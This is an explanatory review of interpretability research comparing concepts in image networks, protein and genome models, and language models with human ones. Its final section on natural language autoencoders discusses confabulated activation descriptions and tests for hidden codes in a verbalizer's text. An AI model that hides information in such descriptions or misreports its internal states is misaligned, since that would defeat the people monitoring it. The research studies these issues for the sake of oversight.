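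A computer adjusts the weights until they predict the choices as well as possible, and drops dimensions on which hardly any object has much weight. People then name the remaining dimensions by looking at the objects with the highest weights on each.

Suppose one dimension means "vehicle" and another "red". A fire engine has weights of 1.5 and 1, an ambulance 1.5 and 0, and a tomato 0 and 1. The dot products are 2.25 for the two vehicles, 1 for the two red things and 0 for the ambulance and the tomato, so the tomato is the odd one out 72% of the time. For an observer who cares more about colour, and might have weights of 1 for "vehicle" and 2 for "red", the ambulance is the odd one out 94% of the time.

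An image network can't answer questions, so researchers calculate its choice from its activations for the three images. They find the pair with the largest dot product and count the third image as the odd one out.

### An "animal" dimension that includes cages

*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to VGG-16, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. VGG-16 is closely related to the network that Woo and colleagues used on cuttlefish skin. The method produced 70 dimensions from 20 million calculated choices, compared with 68 dimensions for people.

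Two experts then rated every dimension without knowing whether it came from people or a network. They called a dimension visual if its objects looked alike, as round or green things do, and semantic if its objects were the same kind of thing, such as food. The human dimensions were mainly semantic, while the network's were mainly visual or mixed. Four other networks also relied more on appearance than people did, though the visual bias was smaller in one of them, CLIP, which learns to match images with captions.

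This is surprising in networks trained to name or describe objects, though people may also rely mainly on appearance when they recognise something at a glance, and use other knowledge when they have time to compare objects. Mahner and colleagues leave that question open.

Across all pairs of objects, the similarities for people and for VGG-16 had a correlation of 0.55. The best-matched dimensions had correlations of up to 0.80, but even these differed in which objects they covered. The network's animal dimension gave very low scores to some animals and high scores to cages and mesh. Its string dimension included things that weren't stringy, perhaps because they were thin and curved.

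Earlier checks had supported the labels. Heat maps showed that each dimension responded to the relevant parts of an image, and images generated to maximise a dimension matched its label. Changing an object's colour, shape or background mostly had the predicted effect. But an image generated to maximise the animal dimension can't show which animals the dimension leaves out. To find those, researchers needed an independent list of what people count as animals, which the human dimension supplied.

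People and the network also often made the same choice for different reasons, just as the crows might either count seeds or estimate their number. Agreement varies by topic. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports that concepts related to food and animals are easy to recover from networks, but that the fit is weak for sports-related and royal objects.

### Language models lean the other way

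Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave the 4.7 million triplets to two models that are now several generations old. ChatGPT-3.5 received a written description of each object, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 saw the photographs. The researchers kept 66 dimensions for each model to match an earlier human set. One label per dimension was enough to explain 60 of ChatGPT's dimensions, 57 of Gemini's and 62 of the human ones.

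Both models had more semantic dimensions than people, the opposite of the bias in image networks. People had dimensions for red, white, black and tubular things that the models lacked, while the models had separate dimensions for frozen treats, headwear and livestock. Gemini had a dimension for insects where people had one for animals and another for disgusting things. Du and colleagues point out that people can tell vegetables from other food even without a separate dimension for vegetables. The models and people group familiar things differently, which is the mildest kind of divergence.

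ChatGPT lacked colour dimensions partly because the experiment gave it general definitions instead of the photographs. But *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap when comparing models with human ratings of about 4,400 words. Gemini saw the photographs and still had no dimension for red or black.

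How human-like the models seem depends on how strongly a model's dimension must correlate with a human one to count as a match. Du and colleagues count 38 of the 66 dimensions as shared by people and both models, but they required a correlation of only 0.2. At a threshold of 0.4, 42 of Gemini's dimensions and 31 of ChatGPT's matched a human one. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (Sanders, Dickson and colleagues, 2025) reports a strong match between the main axes of people's and models' similarity judgments of natural objects. *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, however, reports that when GPT-4o compared materials, it made the same choice as people on only 47% of triplets, against 33% expected from guessing.

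A model's answers can also be more human-like than its activations. Du and colleagues compared the two in Qwen2-VL, an open model that takes both images and text. Object similarities derived from its answers correlated at 0.70 with human similarities, while those derived from its activations correlated at 0.42. The activations came from the part of the model that processes images, so the language part may have made the answers more human-like, having learned from text which things people consider alike. Someone who judged this model by its answers would therefore overestimate how well human labels fit its image representations.

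### Images that people can't recognise

All these comparisons used ordinary objects, so they show which differences between such objects matter to a network, but show little about what else it would treat as the same. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, using metamers, which are physically different stimuli that a system can't tell apart. For example, a screen's mixture of red and green light can look the same as pure yellow light because both affect the receptors in our eyes in the same way.

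To make a metamer for a network, Feather and colleagues recorded the activations f(x₀) that a photograph x₀ produced at one layer. They then started from random noise, x, and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to reduce

‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖

The network's weights stayed the same throughout. Later layers receive only what earlier layers pass on, so once the activations match at one layer, they match at every later layer. The network therefore gives the adjusted noise the same label as the photograph.

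Feather and colleagues asked people to sort these metamers into 16 categories. People could recognise those made from early layers, but did worse with each later stage and were close to chance (about 6%) by the last stages. Many of these images looked like noise. The pattern held for all ten standard image networks they tested and for two networks that recognise speech. It also held for networks trained without labels, so human labelling wasn't the cause.

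Metamers may well exist because training never required the networks to distinguish such noise from photographs. They therefore needn't cause mistakes on ordinary images, but they still matter for interpretation. Suppose a researcher finds a pattern of activations that occurs for photographs of cats and for no other photographs, and labels it "cat". If certain kinds of noise also produce the pattern, the label describes only part of what produces it. Heiligenberg and Bastian likewise learned what electric fish respond to by using signals that never occur in nature.

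Three of the networks had ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark for predicting brain activity, and people still couldn't recognise their late-stage metamers. Changes to training or architecture made metamers easier to recognise, but those from late stages always remained much harder to recognise than real photographs.

Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to other networks. The metamers that other networks failed to recognise tended to be the ones people failed to recognise. So part of what a network ignores is specific to that network rather than something every system must ignore to recognise objects.

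### Accuracy and the primate brain

For years, networks that were better at naming objects were also better at predicting the activity of neurons in monkeys. To test this, researchers fit a linear formula that uses a network's activations to predict recordings from the inferotemporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of object vision, then check it on other recordings. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report that the relationship has reversed. The fit improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, where the best network explained about half the variation in the neurons' activity. As accuracy rose further, the fit got worse.

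Linsley and colleagues found the same reversal with a second set of recordings and hundreds of networks, of which 111 matched human accuracy and four exceeded it. One of those four, EVA-02 (2023), fitted the recordings no better than MobileNetV3 (2019).

One group of researchers thinks that the most accurate networks have found visual strategies that primates don't use. To check, they asked people to mark the parts of an image that seemed important for recognising an object, and compared these with the parts that most affected each network's decision. The best match came from a network of middling accuracy, which captured about half the variation in people's markings. More accurate networks matched less well and relied more on background textures, watermarks and printed labels.

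The reversal concerns the best-fitting networks at each level of accuracy, not the average network. It may also be due as much to ImageNet as to vision. If photographs of one kind of object often carry the same watermark, a network that uses the watermark will score higher without recognising the object itself any better. Linsley and colleagues improved the fit to IT cortex by training networks to rely on the same parts of an image as people do. Networks can therefore be highly accurate without using unfamiliar strategies, but training for accuracy alone seems to favour such strategies.

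### Training models to use human categories

Another team, led by Lukas Muttenthaler, used odd-one-out choices to make networks more human-like. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes the work, which appeared in *Nature*. Most people shown a fox, a starfish and a cat pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat because they give more weight to background colour and texture.

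The human choices cover only a few thousand images. A large model trained directly on so few would fit them too closely and forget much of what it knew. The researchers therefore worked in three steps:

1. They took a strong image model, left its weights unchanged and trained a small addition to it on the human choices.
2. They used this "teacher" to make millions of new odd-one-out choices about a million other images.
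3. They trained other models, the "students", on the teacher's choices.

The training moved images of two dogs closer together in the students' representations, and images of an owl and a truck further apart. Lampinen and Greff report that the students agreed with people much more often, including on a new set of odd-one-out questions. The students also tended to be less certain on questions that people took longer to answer. They were better at learning a new category from a single image, and more reliable when the type of image changed.

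*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models trained towards human judgments in this way. The training improved predictions of human choices and of activity in monkeys' IT cortex. In eight of the nine, it also made the models' dimensions more like those of other models.

This suggests that instead of learning a model's categories, we could train the model to use ours. But the students learned from a teacher model's guesses about what people would choose, so they may have picked up its errors. They could also still differ from people in ways that comparing three photographs doesn't reveal, such as those the metamers revealed.

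### Do models converge?

This retraining would be unnecessary if models came to share human concepts just by improving. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that models at least come to resemble one another as they become more capable. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that networks' representations grow more alike, even if one network processes images and another text, and that all are approaching the same statistical model of reality.

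Two models may hold different quantities of numbers, in no common order, so researchers can't compare activations directly. They compare relations between items instead. They give an image model 1,024 pictures and a language model the 1,024 matching texts, then look up each item's k nearest neighbours in each model, usually with k = 10. The score is the average share of neighbours in common:

score = (1/n) Σ |Nₓ(i) ∩ Nᵧ(i)| / k

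Here n is the number of items, and Nₓ(i) and Nᵧ(i) are the neighbours of item i in the two models. If a picture of a lighthouse and the text about it share three of their ten neighbours, that item scores 0.3. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01 by chance.

This score is local because it uses only each item's closest neighbours. Global scores, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), use the similarities between all pairs of items. Both kinds seemed to rise as models became more capable.

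Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. One reason is that their activations are wider, meaning that each contains more numbers. CKA rises with the ratio of this width to the number of items, even when the two sets of activations are random and unrelated. Some models in these comparisons had a width eight times the number of items. The other reason is that larger models have more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so two models with two layers each give four chances of a high score, while two with 128 layers each give 16,384.

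Their remedy is to shuffle the items, so that the lighthouse picture is paired with, say, a text about a violin. They repeat the whole comparison many times with shuffled pairs, including the search for the best layers, and find the score τ that shuffled pairs exceed only about 5% of the time. The corrected score is

corrected score = max[(score − τ) / (1 − τ), 0]

If a raw score is 0.4 and shuffled pairs often reach 0.3, the corrected score is only 0.14. A perfect score stays at 1.

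Gröger and colleagues recalculated the scores for 204 pairs of image and language models. The correction lowered CKA's correlation with the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA scores no longer rose steadily with model size. The neighbour score's correlation stayed at about 0.85. They conclude that models are becoming more alike in which items they place close together, but not in the overall arrangement or the distances between items. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, since Aristotle was Plato's student and wrote about relations between things.

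### Neighbours or distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. The neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. Either difference could explain why one trend survived and the other didn't.

Separating them required a global score that ignores distances. Suppose a government wants to connect 1,024 towns by road, directly or through other towns, using the least possible length of road. The shortest network has 1,023 roads and no loops, and mathematicians call it a minimum spanning tree. You and colleagues built such a tree for the items in each model and counted the share of links that two models had in common. After the same correction, this score also tended to rise with model ability. It ranked the 204 pairs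 of models almost exactly as the neighbour score did, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

They then tested distances by giving each shared link or neighbour a weight that shrinks if the two models disagree about its length:

weight = exp(−|log Dₓ − log Dᵧ| / τ)

Dₓ and Dᵧ are the lengths in the two models after rescaling, and τ now sets how strict the test is. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost zero at τ = 0.01.

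| Strictness | Share of local score that remains | Share of global score that remains |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| τ = 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| τ = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some drop is inevitable, since any mismatch lowers the weight. More tellingly, the tendency for better models to agree more also faded as the test became stricter. But by a rough calculation from the first two rows, the lengths of shared links typically differed by only about 10–20%.

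You et al. conclude that what matters is whether a score depends on distances, not whether it is local or global. Their evidence on distances is good, but their global score, which uses a minimum spanning tree, is partly local. The tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. One such link can do this for at most two items, so at least 512 of the 1,023 links join nearest neighbours. This may be largely why the local and global scores agree so closely. The tree does show that models also agree on the links that join clusters, but not that they agree on how distant items relate.

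### Why agreement between models isn't agreement with people

Models can agree with one another and still differ from people, as most vision models do over the fox, the starfish and the cat. We also can't tell from shared neighbours alone why the models place those items close together. Two models might place photographs of a polar bear and a snowy owl close together because the animals live in the Arctic, or because the photographs are mostly white. Comparing image models with language models helps somewhat, since language models learn from text written by people and don't process the photographs' white backgrounds. But a match between the two kinds of model could still come from simple associations between words and colours.

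Mahner and colleagues (2026) examined whether image models that resemble one another also resemble people, using 162 models. They reduced each model's similarities between 22,248 photographs to 50 dimensions, then scored each dimension by how consistently it reappeared in the other models. Raters looked at the top 64 images for each of 1,059 dimensions and said whether the images shared a meaning, an appearance, both or neither.

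The dimensions that models shared most widely were usually ones that people could understand. Raters found no common meaning or appearance in 4% of the most shared dimensions, compared with 78% of the least shared. The more widely a model's dimensions were shared, the better it predicted human odd-one-out choices (a correlation of 0.76) and activity in monkeys' IT cortex (0.74). So for pictures of objects, agreement between models is some evidence of agreement with people. The evidence is modest for any single model, because the more widely shared half of its dimensions predicted 42% of human choices and the less shared half predicted 37%, where guessing would give 33%.

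Neither a model's size nor its accuracy on ImageNet predicted how widely its dimensions were shared. This counts against assuming that better image models will be easier to interpret. It doesn't contradict the results on neighbours, which concern different models and a different measure.

Removing a little-shared dimension also harmed the description of which images a model treats as similar about as much as removing a widely shared one did. A researcher who kept only the dimensions that people could name would therefore discard much of what distinguishes images in that model. Some of the unnamed dimensions may be mixtures that the method failed to separate, rather than unfamiliar concepts. The researchers didn't intervene on any of them to see whether the model's output changed. The unnamed dimensions meet at most one of Pierucci and colleagues' three criteria for a xeno-representation,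 resistance to interpretation.

The widely shared dimensions may be easy to understand partly because the photographs showed everyday objects and people had built most of the models for tasks they find useful. In a group of 25 networks with the same design and training images, those trained to recognise objects or scenes had the most widely shared dimensions, and the one trained to remove noise from images had the least widely shared. Mahner and colleagues suggest testing models on images with little human relevance, which contain fewer familiar categories for models to share.

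## Protein and genome models: features that match no existing label

Nobody wrote the sequences of natural proteins and genomes, so a model trained on them can't pick up human concepts from its data the way a language model can from text. People still choose which organisms to sequence, and they name the features found in the model. But if a feature matches no existing label, biologists can often go back to the protein or genome and measure what is there.

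A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does. ESM-2, a widely used protein language model, learned by predicting hidden amino acids, about 15% of a sequence, from the others (*Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, 2026).

### Matching features to a database

*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) trained SAEs on all six layers of a small version of ESM-2, turning the 320 numbers for each amino acid into 10,240 features. It compared these features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of reviewed protein entries with labels for things like binding sites and structural motifs.

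The features were often much narrower than the labels. One was active on just two positions in each of the 45 tyrosine recombinases (enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA) in the test set, and it never marked anything else. The labelled regions are hundreds of amino acids long, so by an ordinary count the feature found only 1.1% of what it should have. Simon and Zou therefore counted a region as found if the feature was active anywhere inside it. Their score was

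F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here precision is the share of the feature's active positions that have the label, and recall is the share of labelled regions where the feature is active. A feature counted as a match for a label if its F1 was above 0.5 in both of two separate sets of 25,000 proteins.

In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a concept, compared with at most 46 individual neurons. When the researchers shuffled the model's weights and repeated the procedure, no feature matched a concept, although hundreds responded to a single kind of amino acid. This control separated trained from random models more clearly than the one Heap and colleagues ran on language models, because matching a binding site takes more than recognising one token.

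A feature can match a label and still respond to something broader. Three similar features received the label for a barrel-shaped structure found in one family of bacterial receptors. One was specific to that family (F1 = 0.998), but the other two responded to barrels in general (0.793 and 0.611). The feature that scored 0.611 got the family's label because it was the closest one available. Even if that feature found every barrel in the family, more than half of its active positions would be outside them.

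### Following up the rest

Swiss-Prot concepts matched fewer than 20% of the features across all layers. To describe more of them, Simon and Zou used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each of 1,200 features, they gave it a table of proteins, Swiss-Prot's information about each protein, and how active the feature was on it. Claude wrote a description of the feature and used it to predict the feature's activity in other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and true activity was 0.72, and it hardly depended on how well the feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept.

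One of these features marks a coil of repeating six-amino-acid units. Biologists call this structure a hexapeptide beta helix, but Swiss-Prot has no label for it. The high correlations are weaker evidence than they look because Claude predicted only the feature's peak activity in each protein. A description could score well by naming the right protein family without identifying which amino acids the feature marks.

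Some apparent mistakes turned out to be gaps in the database. One feature marks a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a short motif that binds metal ions. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label. In the exception, the region around the amino acid looked much like the labelled ones, and a second database, InterPro, lists a Nudix motif in that protein. Another feature similarly led to a missing label for a type of protein-cutting enzyme. For a group of enzymes that attach sugars, the features suggested binding sites that no database had recorded, and these still need to be tested.

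Simon and Zou also intervened on three features that they had found by the spacing of their activity. In collagen-like proteins, where every third amino acid is glycine, these features are active on each glycine. Increasing them at one glycine made the model more likely to predict glycine three positions later, where nothing had been edited. Increasing features for glycine in general affected only the edited position. So the model uses the periodic features, although steering more complex patterns is harder because it isn't obvious what result would count as success.

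### Why the unmatched share varies so much

*RumiFold* (2026), a paper on a language model trained to fold proteins, compared SAE features with over 9,000 Swiss-Prot concepts. It labelled 13.7% of the features, against 1.1% for an untrained SAE. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) found that 52.4% of features in Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells, were significantly linked to at least one of five databases.

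No features are left unmatched in ESMC, a successor to ESM-2. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that a group of GPT-5 agents described all 16,384 features of one SAE and sorted them into 14 categories. The 11 categories with published counts, such as structural motifs (3,096) and ligand-binding sites (2,984), cover 16,113 of the features.

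The share of features left unmatched depends so heavily on the matching procedure that it's a poor measure of how unfamiliar a model's concepts are. Matching against a database leaves a feature unlabeled if nothing fits well enough, but a language model prompted for a description will nearly always produce one, in terms it learned from existing biology. The difference in unmatched share between ESM-2 and ESMC therefore doesn't show that ESMC's concepts are more human.

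### A virus feature in Evo 2

Evo 2 models DNA in much the way ESM-2 models proteins. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe it in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2025). It learned to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence by training on 9.3 trillion letters, without annotations showing where genes begin or what they do.

The researchers trained an SAE on one layer and looked for features that were more active in stretches of DNA containing a known element. They found features for genes, for the helices and sheets in the proteins those genes encode, and for the boundaries between exons (the parts of a gene that a cell keeps) and introns (the parts it cuts out). The boundary features also worked on the woolly mammoth genome, which wasn't in the training data, though this is a fairly mild test because mammoths were close relatives of living elephants.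 *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* reports that Evo 2's SAE features were more interpretable than its raw activations in 42 of 55 evaluations.

The features formed without labels, but this search started from labels, so it can't show how many features match no label. In the most interesting result, a feature associated with prophages (viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome) was also active outside that category, on CRISPR spacers. These are short pieces of viral and other foreign DNA that bacteria store between identical repeats as a record of past infections.

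One feature in Evo 2 is active on both prophages and the spacers between CRISPR repeats. When Brixi and colleagues replaced the spacers with scrambled DNA, the feature was still active. They conclude that Evo 2 associates spacers with viruses, rather than having simply memorised viral sequences. The label "viral DNA" can't be quite right, because scrambled spacers don't come from any virus. The feature groups familiar things differently, putting prophages together with whatever sits between CRISPR repeats.

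The feature was also active in regions that geNomad, a program for finding viral DNA, hadn't marked. Some of these regions contained genes typical of prophages, so geNomad may have missed prophages there. However, *LAMBDA*, an independent benchmark for finding prophages, found that the feature marked them cleanly in some genomes but was noisy or active in the wrong places in others. The feature's average score was 0.636, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while a neural network classifier built on Evo 2 scored 0.680.

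Laboratory experiments could settle whether some of the disputed regions are prophages. Stressing a bacterium makes many intact prophages cut themselves out of the genome and produce virus particles, which researchers can detect. A negative result would be less informative, because many old prophages are too damaged to do this.

### Gap, artefact or discovery

An unmatched feature may track something that biologists know but the database lacks. As in the Nudix case, researchers can check this by comparing the unlabelled examples with labelled ones and then consulting a second source. Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025) turned this into a procedure in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*. It matches features against more than 20 sources and checks whether the regions where a feature is active have similar structures. A feature that still has no match should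 go to specialists, since much biological knowledge is in papers but not in databases.

The feature may instead be an artefact of the SAE. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025) note that features in protein models often mix several concepts, and Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview* explains that the SAE's size can determine whether metal-binding sites share one feature or have several. Such an artefact will often disappear when researchers retrain the SAE with another seed or size. If the feature also appears in a model with shuffled weights, it probably reflects simple regularities in the sequences.

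Ruling out the other two explanations isn't enough to show that a feature tracks a distinction biology hasn't named. Related proteins share many amino acids because they descend from a common ancestor, so a feature could track a real distinction in ancestry, such as an unnamed branch of a family, without marking anything that affects how the protein works. MIT CSAIL's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models* reports that, in another study, protein family was among the properties SAE features were most likely to encode.

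An experiment could test whether an unexplained feature tracks more than evolutionary conservation. Suppose the feature marks one amino acid in each of 50 proteins. Researchers could change that amino acid in some of the proteins and, in others, change an equally conserved amino acid that the feature doesn't mark. If changing the marked ones does more damage, or damages the same function each time, conservation alone doesn't explain what the feature marks. The researchers would need to choose the feature and the positions before seeing the results. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) selected and displayed its Evo 2 features on the same data, so it calls them candidate associations, not validated features.

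Much of the data for this kind of test already exists. In deep mutational scanning, a laboratory makes thousands of versions of a protein, each with a small change, and measures how well each one works. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compared such measurements with SAE features that had not been fitted to them. The protein lost more function when a mutation silenced a feature at more positions. These features all matched known labels, such as "ATP binding site", but the comparison doesn't need labels, so researchers could also run it on features that match none.

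In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) used SAE features to predict properties such as how well a protein withstands heat. Some of the features that helped with prediction had no known function, and the researchers treat these as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms.

### An Alzheimer's signal tested on other patients

One prediction that started from a model's features has been tested on independent data. It concerns Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human DNA and methylation, the chemical tags that help control which genes are active. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood, and researchers at the company Prima Mente used Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from these fragments in a group of 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

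In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, the interpretability company Goodfire investigated what the model based its predictions on. Using an SAE and a method for tracing each feature's influence, the researchers found that nine features accounted for most of the performance. All nine correlated strongly with the length of the DNA fragments. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier work had linked it to Alzheimer's.

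They then built a simple classifier without the model, using only fragment lengths. From 2,478 measurements, they kept the 11 that were most consistently useful in the original group, then tested the classifier on 25 people from a different study. The table gives the chance that the classifier scores a random patient higher than a random healthy person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Information used | Score on the new group | 95% confidence interval |
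|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length did better than guessing, but with only 25 people the intervals overlap a lot, so its advantage over methylation is uncertain. The combined classifier was no better than guessing at detecting Parkinson's disease (0.51), which suggests it isn't just detecting a general sign of brain disease. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might still reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease, and that finding out will take laboratory work.

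The nine features involve the length of DNA fragments, which is a familiar concept, but their connection with Alzheimer's was unfamiliar. The way Pleiades arranges the lengths comes closest to an unnamed distinction. They lie along a U-shaped curve, and several stand out because of the curve's shape. One is 167 letters, about the length of DNA that wraps around one of the protein spools in a cell nucleus, plus a short linker. Only some of the others match lengths that biologists already consider significant.

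### A protein without a known function

Another prediction concerns TMEM65, a protein in cell membranes that is linked to mitochondrial disease but whose function was unknown. The nonprofit Biohub (2026), which developed ESMC, uses the model's features to map 6.8 billion proteins in its ESM Atlas. In an interview for Benchling's *Behind the Model*, Biohub's Sal Candido says that the Atlas showed similarities between TMEM65 and proteins that carry ions across membranes inside the cell. Laboratory experiments have since identified TMEM65 as a sodium-calcium exchanger.

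An unnamed feature would need this kind of confirmation, but here the protein lacked a label, and the features connected it to a function that biologists already understood. Candido is also describing his own team's product, and doesn't say whether anyone recorded the prediction before the experiments. In other laboratory work, Biohub used a related model to design new proteins that bind to targets involved in cancer and immunity. Between 15% and 88% of the designs worked, depending on the type and target. Those results show that the models have learned a lot about how proteins interact, but they don't identify what any single feature tracks.

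### What nature can check

Researchers can check a protein feature without a laboratory by comparing it with facts that were not in the model's training data. ESM-2 was trained only on amino acid sequences, but folding can bring together amino acids that are far apart on the chain. Simon and Zou found the position where each feature was most active, then measured its activity at neighbouring positions, first along the chain and then in the folded protein. They compared both measurements with shuffled data. Some features were active on groups of amino acids that are close together only after folding. Researchers can tell that such a feature tracks something about the protein's shape without having a name for it. The shapes in this test were predicted by the program AlphaFold, but a laboratory can measure a protein's shape directly.

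Researchers rarely have a check like this for language models. If a feature seems to track politeness, they can test that description only against the judgments of people, or of another model trained on what people wrote. A feature that tracked an unfamiliar property of text would be even harder to confirm, because text has no equivalent of a folded protein to measure.

But measuring the protein can't show whether the model uses the feature, so researchers still need to intervene on the model. Nainani, Reimer and colleagues point out in *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction* that much of the evidence on protein models consists of correlations between features and known concepts.

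## Language models: how much of an internal state can be put into words

Researchers can't check a language model's features against a folded protein, but unlike protein models, language models can write. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic published two methods that use this ability. One trains a copy of a model to describe activations in prose. The other calculates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write. Neither method accounts for the whole activation, but the rest doesn't necessarily consist of concepts people can't express.

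### Turning an activation into prose and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the feature list of an SAE with ordinary English. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation, h, in place of one token of its prompt, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original activation. If its attempt is ĥ, the reconstruction error L is the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², and

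FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the mean activation. If always guessing the mean gives an average squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructor has an error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

The reconstructor learns by supervised training on pairs of descriptions and activations. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training favours those that lead to a smaller reconstruction error. Training does not reward descriptions for being true or even readable, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

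To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a warm start. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one, then trained both halves of the NLA on these lists. A penalty later kept the verbalizer's writing close to the style of these lists. The warm start alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

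The method needs no labels for particular concepts, but the warm start still brings in human categories, because the verbalizer first learns to imitate one model's guesses about another model's internal state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

### Useful themes and invented details

NLAs have helped researchers find things they might not have searched for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. It replied in Russian, for example, to a user who wrote about drinking vodka. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka", and Claude still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they later found such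 examples.

The researchers also edited a description to see how Claude's output changed. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude normally ends the couplet with "rabbit", and the NLA's description at the end of the first line already mentions a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to Claude's activation. When the added difference was large enough, Claude stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

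But the descriptions contain a lot of invented detail, or confabulation. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA's description included a source, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage doesn't mention. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a passage's themes were right, compared with 28% of claims about names and 24% about other details. The overall rate of false claims stayed roughly the same during training. Removing a true claim from a description tended to harm reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too unreliable to use for checking individual claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens.

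### Starting from false descriptions

If good reconstruction required true descriptions, an NLA that started with false ones should learn to correct them. Other researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained one NLA in the usual way and another on descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. For example, Claude described an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art as saying that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. After training both NLAs, they had a newer version of Claude grade the claims in 1,000 descriptions from each as plausible if they were true of the passage.

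| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Although 99.3% of its claims were still implausible, the NLA with the false start reconstructed almost as well as the normal one. Training also made the normal NLA's claims less truthful.

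Training did remove some bad material. In another version, every starting description ended with a call for the destruction of Carthage. This sentence disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 training steps, probably because a sentence that is the same in every description takes up space without helping the reconstructor distinguish one activation from another. A false statement can still help the reconstructor do this if it varies with the passage.

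The false descriptions also contained some truth, because Claude nearly always quoted the passage's last word correctly, even when told to make everything up. That word matters a great deal for reconstruction. An NLA that started from only the final paragraph of each normal description, which describes the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67.

Qwen2.5-7B is fairly small, and these NLAs were trained on a fifth as many documents as the original NLA for that model. Even the normal version was much less accurate than the NLA for Opus 4.6. But the Opus NLA had a lower FVE, about 0.61, so a higher FVE doesn't mean an NLA's descriptions are more truthful.

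### Why readable text and good reconstruction aren't enough

Suppose a verbalizer writes "cats" whenever a passage is about dogs, and "dogs" whenever it is about cats. The reconstructor trained alongside it learns to turn "cats" into the activation for dogs. Every description is then false, even though the text is readable and the reconstruction could be perfect.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in the descriptions by rewording them, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the descriptions probably didn't carry hidden information in their choice of words or their order. These checks wouldn't detect a consistent mislabelling, however, because a false description such as "this passage is about cats" is still false after it is translated.

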